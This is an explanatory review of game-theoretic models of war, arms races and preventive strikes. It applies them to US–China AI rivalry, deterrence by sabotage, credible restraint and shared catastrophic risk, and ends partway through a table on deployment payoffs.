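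In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's first model, sending the late peacekeepers described earlier before a given period, rather than after it, makes peace easier to keep if a sum of payoffs exceeds what the imposed settlement gives each side per period. The sum is the attacker's payoff in that period, plus the payoff of a side in a simultaneous war, minus the victim's payoff. With a settlement worth 8 and payoffs of 4, 1 and −6, the sum is 11, so the peacekeepers should arrive before that period. If the victim has recovered enough to get −1, the sum is 6, and the ceasefire would mainly spare the attacker.

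### How a rare aggressive rival spreads fear

Fear can also come from doubt about a rival's motives, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) consider two governments that each decide whether to build a new weapon. A government loses *d* if only its rival has the weapon, and gains a small amount, μ, if it alone has it. Building costs *c*, which varies between governments and which others cannot observe, partly because it includes political and psychological costs. Nearly all governments would rather nobody built, but the few whose cost is below μ build whatever the rival does.

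These few governments can be enough to make an arms race certain. Suppose *d* is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so that 5% of governments always build. A government that faces a 5% chance of an armed rival does better to build if its cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88, which is true of 11% of governments. An 11% chance of an armed rival raises that threshold, so the share that builds grows to 18%, then 27%, 37% and so on, until every government builds after eight steps.

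The chain continues until every government builds, however small μ is, if *d* times the share of governments with costs of at most *c* is at least *c* for every value of *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails if few governments are nearly aggressive. For example, if 5% had costs below 0.4 and the other 95% had costs between 6 and 8, the 5% would frighten nobody into building. This is why a 5% suspicion was harmless in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which has no nearly aggressive governments.

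The model does not include growing stocks, but *d* stands for how much the new weapon matters. A higher *d* makes the multiplier condition easier to meet, so a more powerful weapon lets fear spread among governments that would have ignored a weaker one.

Talk can stop the spread even though nobody can enforce a promise. At first sight it should not, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so would send whatever message sounds most peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the governments sort themselves all the same:

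- Governments with high costs send a friendly message and mean it.
- The most aggressive governments send the same message and then build.
- Governments with fairly low costs, which mainly want to match what the rival does, send a hostile message.

Two hostile messages lead both sides to hold back, because the most aggressive governments never send them. If one message is hostile and the other friendly, both sides build. After two friendly messages, each side knows that its rival is either peaceful or very aggressive, and not one of the near-aggressive governments that form the links in the chain. Peaceful governments can then hold back. If very aggressive governments are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

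The result does not cover every kind of fear. Talk cannot repair the faulty warning systems in Schelling's account, and it does not help if most governments would gain so much from a first strike that they would attack a peaceful rival. Openness works more simply, because no chain can form if even one government's cost is publicly known to be high enough.

### Bargaining and the commitment problem

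Two states that know a war will be destructive could avoid it by agreeing to the outcome it would probably produce, so it is puzzling that states fight. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, trace this puzzle to the Coase theorem, the idea from economics that people who negotiate freely will not pass up a deal that benefits them all. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made the puzzle central to the study of war.

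Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. State A would have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each state would suffer losses worth 10 in it. A can expect 60 from fighting and B 20, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80. If larger arsenals doubled each state's losses to 20, the acceptable range would widen to 50–90. More destructive power should therefore make a settlement easier to find.

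Fearon asked what could stop rational governments from finding such a deal. A prize that cannot be divided might, but he put more weight on two other causes. One is private information that states have reason to misrepresent. If B wrongly believes that A would win only 40% of the time, B expects 50 from war and will concede at most 50, while A will accept no less than 60. A could claim to be stronger than it looks, but a weak state would claim the same, and showing the evidence may ruin a weapon that depends on secrecy. At a war cost of 20 each, B would concede up to 60 and A would accept 50, so the same mistake would no longer prevent a deal. Larger stocks that raise the war cost therefore help if both sides can judge them, but stocks that grow in secret also leave more room for misjudgement.

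The other cause is the commitment problem, which Robert Powell developed further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war today keeps it for both. A would win with a probability of 80% today, but only 20% tomorrow. Each side loses 10 by fighting, so A can expect 150 from attacking today. If A waits, it can get at most 130. This is the whole 100 today and 30 tomorrow, because B could then expect 70 from a war and would concede no more than the remainder. A therefore attacks, although both sides know all the numbers and would both gain from a deal that lasted.

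This is the logic of preventive war. Inspections cannot remove the motive to attack, because neither side is mistaken. War losses above 20 for each side would prevent the attack in this example, and so would a slower shift in strength. Growth in both stocks can support peace while a rapid change in the balance between them destroys it, so a forecast needs figures for both the growth and the change in balance.

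A declining state's doubt about a rising state's goals can make preventive war less likely. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of the rising state. A hostile rising state has reason to cooperate until it is strong, so cooperation is weak evidence of friendly intentions. If the declining state responds with limited containment short of war, a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly, and cooperation becomes a more credible signal. In the model, this is enough to dissuade the declining state from war even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war remains rational only if the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

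### Hidden programmes and deliberate ambiguity

In the simplest version of the commitment problem, the balance of power shifts by itself, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts instead come from military investments, which a government chooses to make and a rival can therefore deter. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, a government may hope to complete it and present the new balance as a fait accompli. Its rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence of an investment.

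A simple model shows why some preventive strikes must hit innocent states. Suppose a strike does 20 units of harm to state A, the attacker, while letting state B finish its weapon does A 100. A should strike if it thinks the chance that B is arming is above 20%. If A can see what B does, B never arms and A never strikes. If A sees nothing, this can't last, because A would have no reason to strike a B that never armed, and B would arm if it were safe from attack. In the only equilibrium, B arms 20% of the time and A strikes just often enough to leave B indifferent between arming and not arming. Four strikes in five then hit a state that was not arming. If the weapon were twice as harmful to A, B would arm only 10% of the time, and nine strikes in ten would be mistakes. A weapon more valuable to B would also tempt it more, so A would have to strike more often to discourage it.

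Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, reach almost the opposite conclusion to the preceding argument, which seems to make a strong case for inspections. In their model, a big power is known to be armed, and a small power may try to acquire advanced weapons, at a cost and with some chance of failure. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if it believes its rival is unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's government is a dangerous type that might share its weapons with terrorists.

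If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power invites attack from opportunists, so it always tries to arm. If it refuses inspections, opportunists cannot tell whether it is armed. That doubt protects it even when it has no weapons, so it can arm less often. Saddam Hussein seems to have relied on such doubt in the late 1990s, when he had no weapons of mass destruction but rejected advice to prove it. A small power that does have weapons may also keep quiet, because in this equilibrium the big power would take an open display as a sign that the small power is the dangerous type, and might attack it.

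Ambiguity leads some opportunists to attack a rival that turns out to be armed, and others to leave an unarmed one alone. Even so, if arming is expensive enough for ambiguity to reduce it substantially, every type of big power gains from not knowing. If arming is cheap, the small power arms almost as often under ambiguity, and some opportunists would prefer inspections. If arming is so expensive that a state would not arm even when others could see it was unarmed, the usual case for inspections holds.

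The two papers' conclusions differ partly because their models let rivals observe different things. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the rival sees a state's investment in arming in time to punish it, so a state that does not invest has nothing to fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors report whether a state has weapons but not whether it tried to get them, and the big power may attack because it learns that the state has none. Openness about programmes therefore discourages arming if restraint keeps a state safe, but openness about arsenals can encourage it if weak states are more likely to be attacked.

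### When the victim cannot identify the attacker

Deterrence by retaliation assumes that the victim knows who attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, drops this assumption in a model motivated by cyberattacks. Several states may attack a defender, who wants to retaliate only against the attacker but receives an imperfect signal of who it was.

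Their central result is that one state's aggression encourages others to attack. Suppose either state X or state Y attacked, and the evidence points to the right one 70% of the time. If both are equally likely to attack, evidence against X makes it 70% likely that X is guilty. If Y is known to attack three times as often as X, the same evidence makes it only 44% likely. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 60% certain would not retaliate against X in the second case, so X has more reason to attack.

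Better evidence does not always strengthen deterrence. The paper finds that deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks while remaining equally able to identify the attacker. But it can weaken if the source of the extra attacks detected is hard to identify, or if the defender seeks too much certainty. Suppose a defender retaliates whenever it is 70% sure that X attacked. New forensic tools then make it certain half the time and only 40% sure the other half, and it retaliates only when certain. It makes fewer mistakes, but X is less likely to face retaliation. A defender that can commit to a policy in advance does better, although the best policy is not always to retaliate more.

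This model does not include capability stocks as a variable, but it implies that more retaliatory power adds little deterrence if the defender will not use it on the evidence it has. If mistaken retaliation becomes more damaging as arsenals grow, the defender may require stronger evidence before retaliating, and a larger stock may then deter less than a smaller one.

### The models compared

Some entries on larger stocks are inferences, because several of these models treat arming as a single decision, with no stock that grows.

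| Source of danger | What is uncertain | What a larger stock does | Whether openness helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed under complete information | Nothing | Equal growth helps peace; one-sided growth harms it | Both sides already know everything |
| Fear of surprise attack | How the rival reads the situation | Equal growth can help or harm; a large lead for one side can help | Barely, if it only makes private readings more precise |
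| A rare aggressive rival | How willing the rival is to arm | A more powerful weapon spreads fear more easily | Yes, even if only one side's motives become public; talk can help too |
| Private information in bargaining | The rival's strength or its cost of war | A costlier war leaves more room for a deal; secret growth invites misjudgement | Yes, if a state can show its strength without losing it |
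| The commitment problem | Nothing | Equal growth helps; a fast shift in the balance can cause preventive war | No, because the missing element is enforcement |
| Hidden investment | Whether the rival is arming | More harmful weapons justify strikes on weaker suspicion | Yes, if it reveals programmes early |
| Deliberate ambiguity | Whether the rival is armed, and what it would do with the weapons | A suspected stock can replace a real one | Often not, because proof of weakness invites attack |
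| Unidentified attackers | Who attacked | Little, unless the defender is willing to retaliate on imperfect evidence | Fewer false alarms help; some other improvements backfire |

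## Models of AI rivalry in which the danger is the other state's lead

In the commitment problem, a state attacks because its rival is growing stronger and no promise the rival makes now can bind it later. Many AI analysts worry about an extreme case, in which AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes how a small lead might grow that large. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far better than people at almost all mental work. Once a state or company has automated AI research, each generation of systems could help build the next. The leader could then use its systems to interfere with rival AI programmes while it built up its economy and, eventually, its armed forces.

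Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the leader would have to make retaliation tolerable, which against a nuclear power requires meeting several difficult technical conditions at once. But a government might attack because it fears such a lead, even if the fear is mistaken. Some of the authors below call such an attack preemptive, but in the terms used so far it is preventive.

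### Gradual and abrupt gains

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, models two states. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If AI improves gradually as a state puts more resources into it, the weaker state has little reason to attack, since an attack would hurt it more than the leader's next small gain would. If AI improves in jumps, the leader's next gain might be decisive, and attacking could hurt the weaker state less than waiting.

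Pruet and colleagues say game theory could formalize this argument, but they cite only a general review and give no model. A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much the pace matters. Suppose the weaker state would lose 100 if its rival became dominant and 30 if it attacked, and that an attack would stop the rival for good.

- If the gain is abrupt, the whole loss comes at once and the weaker state has no second chance to attack. It does better to attack now if it thinks the chance of a jump is above 30%.
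- If the gain is gradual, waiting a year costs 10 if the lead keeps growing, and the state can still attack afterwards, for a total cost of 40. If the lead stalls, waiting costs nothing. Attacking now beats waiting a year only if the chance that the lead will keep growing is above 75%.

The same total is at stake in both cases, but gradual gains give the weaker state time to see whether its fears are justified. Pruet and colleagues similarly write that a state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to act early.

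They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary in others. Even without a jump in every area, one spike could be enough to threaten a rival if it came in an area on which the rival's ability to retaliate depends. Their example is submarines, which carry part of several countries' nuclear deterrents because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, a century's worth of progress would arrive by 2040, while navies were still putting into service submarines designed with slower progress in mind.

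A steady increase in computing power could also produce a sudden military advantage. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning in operations that contain traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. A slight improvement in planning may let a system look just far enough ahead to see those consequences, and so set traps that its rival cannot avoid.

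Pruet and colleagues cite evidence that AI models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first state to reach one important threshold might be the first to reach many. They also cite evidence that other developers have not been far behind the leaders. They do not say whether a broad lead or a close race is more likely.

In this argument, the weaker state assumes that the leader will use its advantage in capability, and is unsure only how soon that advantage will come and how large it will be. Better information could therefore reduce the pressure to attack if it showed that the gains were gradual. Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity" that faster development could even make the rivalry more stable. Her essay appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers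 from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND.

### Root's games between the United States and China

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, combines several of these arguments. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Root models the race towards it as a series of games between the United States and China, each building on the one before. The payoffs below are illustrative and are not Root's.

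The first game is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each country can leave the other's AI programme alone or sabotage it. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **United States sabotages** | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

Both economies grow fastest if neither country sabotages the other. But each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so the game ends in mutual sabotage. This outcome does not depend on uncertainty, since each would choose sabotage even if it were sure the other would not.

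Root then adds "wonder weapons", which are powerful enough to upset the balance between the two countries. In the table, such weapons might raise the payoff from sabotaging a restrained rival from 12 to 20 and lower that rival's payoff from 2 to −10. The predatory incentive rises from 2 to 10 and the preemptive incentive from 3 to 15, so both greed and fear become stronger.

The third step is to let the game repeat. Repetition usually helps cooperation, but Root finds that in this race it adds to the instability. One way this could happen is that a breakthrough removes the loser's power to punish. Suppose that both countries value next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. With the payoffs in the table, mutual restraint is worth 100 over time, while sabotage brings 12 in the first year and 5 a year afterwards, worth 57 in all. Now suppose that sabotage also gives a country some chance of getting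 a wonder weapon first, and so of receiving 20 a year afterwards instead of 5. Each percentage point of that chance adds 1.35 to the value of sabotage. Once the chance is above 32%, sabotage is worth more than restraint, even though the game repeats.

Root next adds the possibility of a preemptive strike, which makes matters worse again. In the illustration, sabotage that gave a 20% chance of winning the race would be worth 84, less than restraint. But if a first strike on the rival's AI programme raised the chance to 50%, striking would be worth about 125. A country that knows its rival can make the same calculation also has to worry about being struck first. Uncertainty about what the rival will do, which did not matter in the first game, then adds to the danger.

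The last game includes risks that build up as the race continues: misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. In the illustration, the first strike worth 125 would be worth less than restraint if a breakthrough carried more than about a 27% chance of leaving the winner with nothing. More powerful AI may raise both the prize and the risk, so its effect on cooperation depends on which grows faster.

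### Does a race invite war?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for the United States building superintelligence before China rests on assumptions that are also reasons not to race. That case assumes that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have reason to attack it before it was finished.

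Katzke and Futerman list three exceptions. A rival would not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. They consider the second unlikely because the project would need so much infrastructure. The third applies only in a close race, which the United States might lose. A large American lead would therefore be more dangerous than a small one, because it would leave the weaker side with no good alternative to an attack.

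Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack a nuclear power, even though doing so could be suicidal, because it might expect to keep the war limited. It could, for example, use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. An attack would risk retaliation, but on their assumptions the rival would be almost certain to lose its own deterrent if it did not attack. They add that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, since the attacker may think them less likely to provoke a full-scale response.

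Uncertainty plays little part in this half of Katzke and Futerman's argument, since a rival has more reason to attack the surer it is that the American project will succeed. It matters more in their proposed solution. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, which has the same logic as the stag hunt. Each state would rather that nobody built superintelligence, and races only if it believes that the other will. Each is then uncertain about what the other will do, and inspections could reduce that uncertainty. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. This is one of their weaker assumptions. Pruet and colleagues note that specialised functions are giving way to general systems, in which private companies invest the most. An inspector might struggle to distinguish a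 commercial model from a superintelligence project.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a much less alarming conclusion: they judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They set out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to three AGI scenarios, focusing more on politics than on technology.

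The two papers contradict each other less than it seems. Katzke and Futerman describe what would follow if superintelligence quickly gave its owner a decisive advantage and everyone knew it. Burdette and Demelash estimate how likely war is overall. If, for example, there were a one in ten chance of all those conditions holding, and an even chance of war if they did, the overall risk from this source would be 5%. That is lower than the language of *The Manhattan Trap* suggests, but it would be very high for a war between nuclear powers.

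Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that the monopolist, like the state in the earlier example that was strong today but would be weak tomorrow, has the means to win now and knows that its advantage will fade. A state that fears a rival's future monopoly would have to fight without AGI, against a threat that may never materialise.

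If they are right, much of the debate focuses on the less likely attacker. Katzke and Futerman, for example, worry mainly about attacks on the leader. But as IAPS notes, a leader could also use its lead against rival AI programmes. A weaker state that fears this has one more reason to act before the leader is ready. In both scenarios that Burdette and Demelash compare, the main uncertainty is about capability, specifically whether AGI would change the balance of power as much as some technologists predict. As in the commitment problem, a state could have reason to attack even if it had no doubt about its rival's intentions.

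### Deterrence by sabotage

If states are likely to attack a rival's AI project when it threatens them, that prospect might deter the rival from starting it. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which could mean anything from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

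Hendrycks and colleagues model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to destroy an attacker's cities after an attack, while a state practising MAIM threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds. They argue that rivals would have reason to act whether or not the developer could control its AI, because a developer that kept control could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI itself could threaten them.

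The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if rivals can both notice a dangerous project in time and damage it, so the probabilities of these two steps multiply. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful bid for dominance and lose 40 if sabotage ruined it. The bid is worth making unless the chance of successful sabotage is above about 71%. If rivals have a 90% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of then disabling it, the combined chance is 72%, which is just enough to deter the bid. If the chance of noticing falls to 60%, the combined chance is 48%, and the state goes ahead.

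In this example, growing capability makes deterrence harder if it mainly increases the value of winning. If the prize doubles to 200, deterrence requires the chance of successful sabotage to be above 83%. Better cyberweapons could raise that chance, but better cyberdefences would lower it.

States may also find it harder to see each other's AI progress. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, which is probably true if it needs enormous new data centres. But Pruet and colleagues warn that important advances could happen inside a small data centre and be almost impossible to see from outside. A satellite can show that a building exists and perhaps how much power it uses, but not what advances have been made inside.

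*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND commentary on the proposal. Mazarr summarised its main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of such an attack is not credible. He adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that a state might reach superintelligence before its rival attacked and then use it to block the attack.

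The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so no single step would obviously justify an attack. Each side would have to guess when its rival was getting too close to superintelligence, while watching for the slightest sign of danger. The RAND analysts fear a hair-trigger standoff in which either side could start a war over a misreading. This resembles Schelling's problem of the faulty warning system, except that the warning concerns a research programme and the attack it warns of may be years away.

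A defender of MAIM could reply that sabotage does not have to mean war. If the means range from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike, a state that is unsure how close its rival has come can start with something small. The target might not treat a small attack as a reason for war, and the saboteur would not need to identify exactly when an all-out attack became justified. But the damage from small attacks is also easier to repair, and the attacks are harder to attribute. If they became routine, the two sides would be in something like the mutual sabotage of Root's first game, and might not have deterred anything.

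In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claimed that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", a line Patell and Guest quote. This claim challenges the alternatives to MAIM. If promises of good behaviour are worthless once a state has superintelligence, its rivals have to be able to stop it earlier, even though it is hard to decide when and the claim does not identify a threshold.

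Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace rested on second-strike capability, whereas MAIM bases stability on readiness for a first strike. He proposes instead that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, keep up with each other in AI, and make their societies and computing infrastructure more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or restricting progress towards AGI.

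The two strategies work against each other. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure so that a rival cannot knock it out, but this also makes a dangerous project harder to sabotage, which weakens MAIM. The choice between them depends on how fast AI capability grows. If gains are gradual, there is no clear threshold for sabotage, but a state also has less need of it because it has time to catch up or adapt. If gains are abrupt, a state has more need to stop its rival but may have too little warning to do so. MAIM works best in the intermediate case, where a decisive advantage is possible and the project gives clear signs well before it succeeds.

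In this debate, the uncertainty is mostly about capability, because a state has to judge how close its rival is to a decisive lead. Deterrence also leaves a developer uncertain whether its rivals will carry out their threat. Supporters of MAIM give the least weight to a rival's intentions, which they assume no state can safely rely on. Mazarr instead looks at what governments currently believe. He reports that American officials expect to stay ahead and that most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which no strategic defeat is approaching. He admits that these views could change, and that a government might still lash out if it wrongly expected a sudden defeat.

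### Which promises of restraint are believable

Patell and Guest examine the possibility that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss, asking how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten the rival's survival. In their games, both sides know that the leader will gain the advantage if nobody stops it, but only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive.

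The leader first sends a signal, such as a public promise or a costly concession. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If it attacks, each side loses *c*. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader gains *V* by exploiting it, while a restrained one gains nothing. The rival would lose more from exploitation than from attacking, so it attacks if it is sure that the leader is aggressive and will exploit its advantage.

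Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken | Works if the penalty is at least *V*, but usually does not reveal the leader's type |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money that it cannot recover | Fails, because an aggressive leader will pay too |
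| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | Fails for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, with the money returned if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Can work if the assets are valuable enough |

A numerical example shows why sunk costs don't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, a restrained leader will give up as much as 20 to avoid a war, because it gains nothing else by doing so. An aggressive leader will give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war saves it 20 and also lets it collect 100 later. An aggressive leader will therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained one is willing to make. In the usual theory of threats, costly actions such as mobilising troops can show that a state is willing to fight. Here they show only that the leader does not want to be attacked, which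 is true of both types.

With a tying-hands signal, the leader makes a promise and is penalized for breaking it. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, even an aggressive leader does better to keep it. Both types then make and keep the promise, so the rival has no reason to attack, even though it still does not know which type it faces. In the basic game, no tying-hands signal can separate the two types, because an aggressive leader that refused to make the promise would be attacked and end up with −20, while making the promise gets it at least zero.

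In one variant, the promise does reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader fears losing its advantage so much that leaving it unused lowers its payoff by *r*. If *r* is at least 20 and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least *V* + *c*, or 120, it refuses to make the promise, because it would rather be attacked now than bind itself and watch its rival catch up. A restrained leader makes the promise and is left in peace, but an aggressive leader's refusal leads to the preventive war that the promise was supposed to avoid.

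As the leader's stock of AI capability grows, so does *V*, and a promise needs a larger penalty behind it. The usual penalties may also become weaker. Other countries can punish a broken promise only if the leader still needs something from them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Assets held abroad have the same weakness, because a sum that matters today may be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, but a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take them back by force.

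A second difficulty is that governments change. In the signalling games, a restrained leader stays restrained, but a new president might have different aims, or the same one might be tempted by overwhelming power. A signal that convinces a rival about the current government may therefore be a poor guide to the aims of the government that eventually has the advantage. Regular diplomacy can update the rival's view of American aims, but private assurances are weak evidence because they are easy to give and both types of leader want to sound peaceful. By contrast, talk stopped arms races in Baliga and Sjöström's model because some governments preferred to send a hostile message.

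Patell and Guest also consider removing the leader's ability to exploit its advantage. The United States could, for example, build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, or weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. If this worked perfectly, the rival would not need to know anything about American intentions. But developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse such requests, and the rival would have to verify both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a system that refused to design weapons might help with general research that led to them. The rival would then be uncertain about American capabilities instead of intentions, and that uncertainty might be no easier to resolve.

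Partial reassurance may be enough if the rival is also unsure about other things, such as whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival would lose 80 if exploited and 20 in a war, so it attacks if it thinks the overall chance of exploitation is above 25%. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it will wait only if it thinks the chance that the United States would then exploit it is below 25%. If it thinks the United States has only an even chance of gaining the advantage, it will wait as long as it puts the chance of exploitation in that case below 50%. Patell and Guest regard this kind of uncertainty as more realistic than the certainty in their basic game, and conclude that it makes restraint much easier to demonstrate convincingly.

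Their more modest proposals for these conditions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. None of these would be convincing alone, and some could backfire. If the Pentagon tried to reassure rivals about American intentions by announcing new rules for weapons developed with AI, they might conclude that such weapons were close and become more worried about American capabilities.

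## Models of AI rivalry in which a catastrophe would strike both sides

In most of the previous section's models, AI is dangerous to the state that falls behind. A shared catastrophe would harm both rivals, whoever caused it. The standard example is loss of control, in which nobody can stop a misaligned AI system. The harm that loss of control could do probably grows as AI systems become more capable.

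Three recent models differ on whether a greater shared danger restrains rivals when either side's recklessness would hurt both. In the first, enough danger makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it. In the second, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In the third, moderate danger permits restraint and high danger rules out an endless race. The main disagreement is over whether a state that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative and do not come from the papers, except where noted.

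### A choice made once, at the start

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*, which is usually smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c* from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

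Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Accelerating against a restrained rival gains 16 and costs *c*. If *c* is 10, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. In general, this happens when

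(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

The right-hand column shows why restraint is not guaranteed. If the rival accelerates, a country loses *c* whatever it does, and accelerating is better by 16 however large *c* is. A race therefore remains an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt.

A larger *c* still makes restraint less fragile. A country can tolerate a chance of up to 1 − 16/*c* that its rival will accelerate, which is 20% if *c* is 20, 47% if it is 30 and 84% if it is 100. The catastrophe hurts both countries equally, so it makes accelerating alone less tempting without making it any worse to be left behind. The weapons in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, by contrast, hurt the victim of a surprise attack most.

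Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger and the prize in the same way, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. If each country had its own slightly different reading of the danger, the global-game argument would favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Restraint would then require *c* to be above 32 instead of 16.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country earns 5 per round if both hold back and 4 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 8. If each threatens to accelerate permanently after any breach, both can keep holding back if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 56%. The model keeps this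 chance constant. If it rose as the technology matured, the threat would lose its deterrent effect towards the end, when the race mattered most. Abraham and colleagues point out that such a threat also requires each country to be able to detect the other's breaches.

### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the end of the race, when two states are each able to deploy AGI and the first deployment ends the game. The system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed it wins a prize *V* and, in the simplest case, its rival gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. Deploying also costs *I*. A state's expected payoff is

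- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* if it deploys first;
- −(1 − π)*D* if its rival deploys first.

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, whatever the value of *D*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 8 and π is 80%.

| Cost of catastrophe *D* | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first |
|---|---|---|
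| 100 | 52 | −20 |
| 1,000 | −128 | −200 |
| 10,000 | −1,928 | −2,000 |

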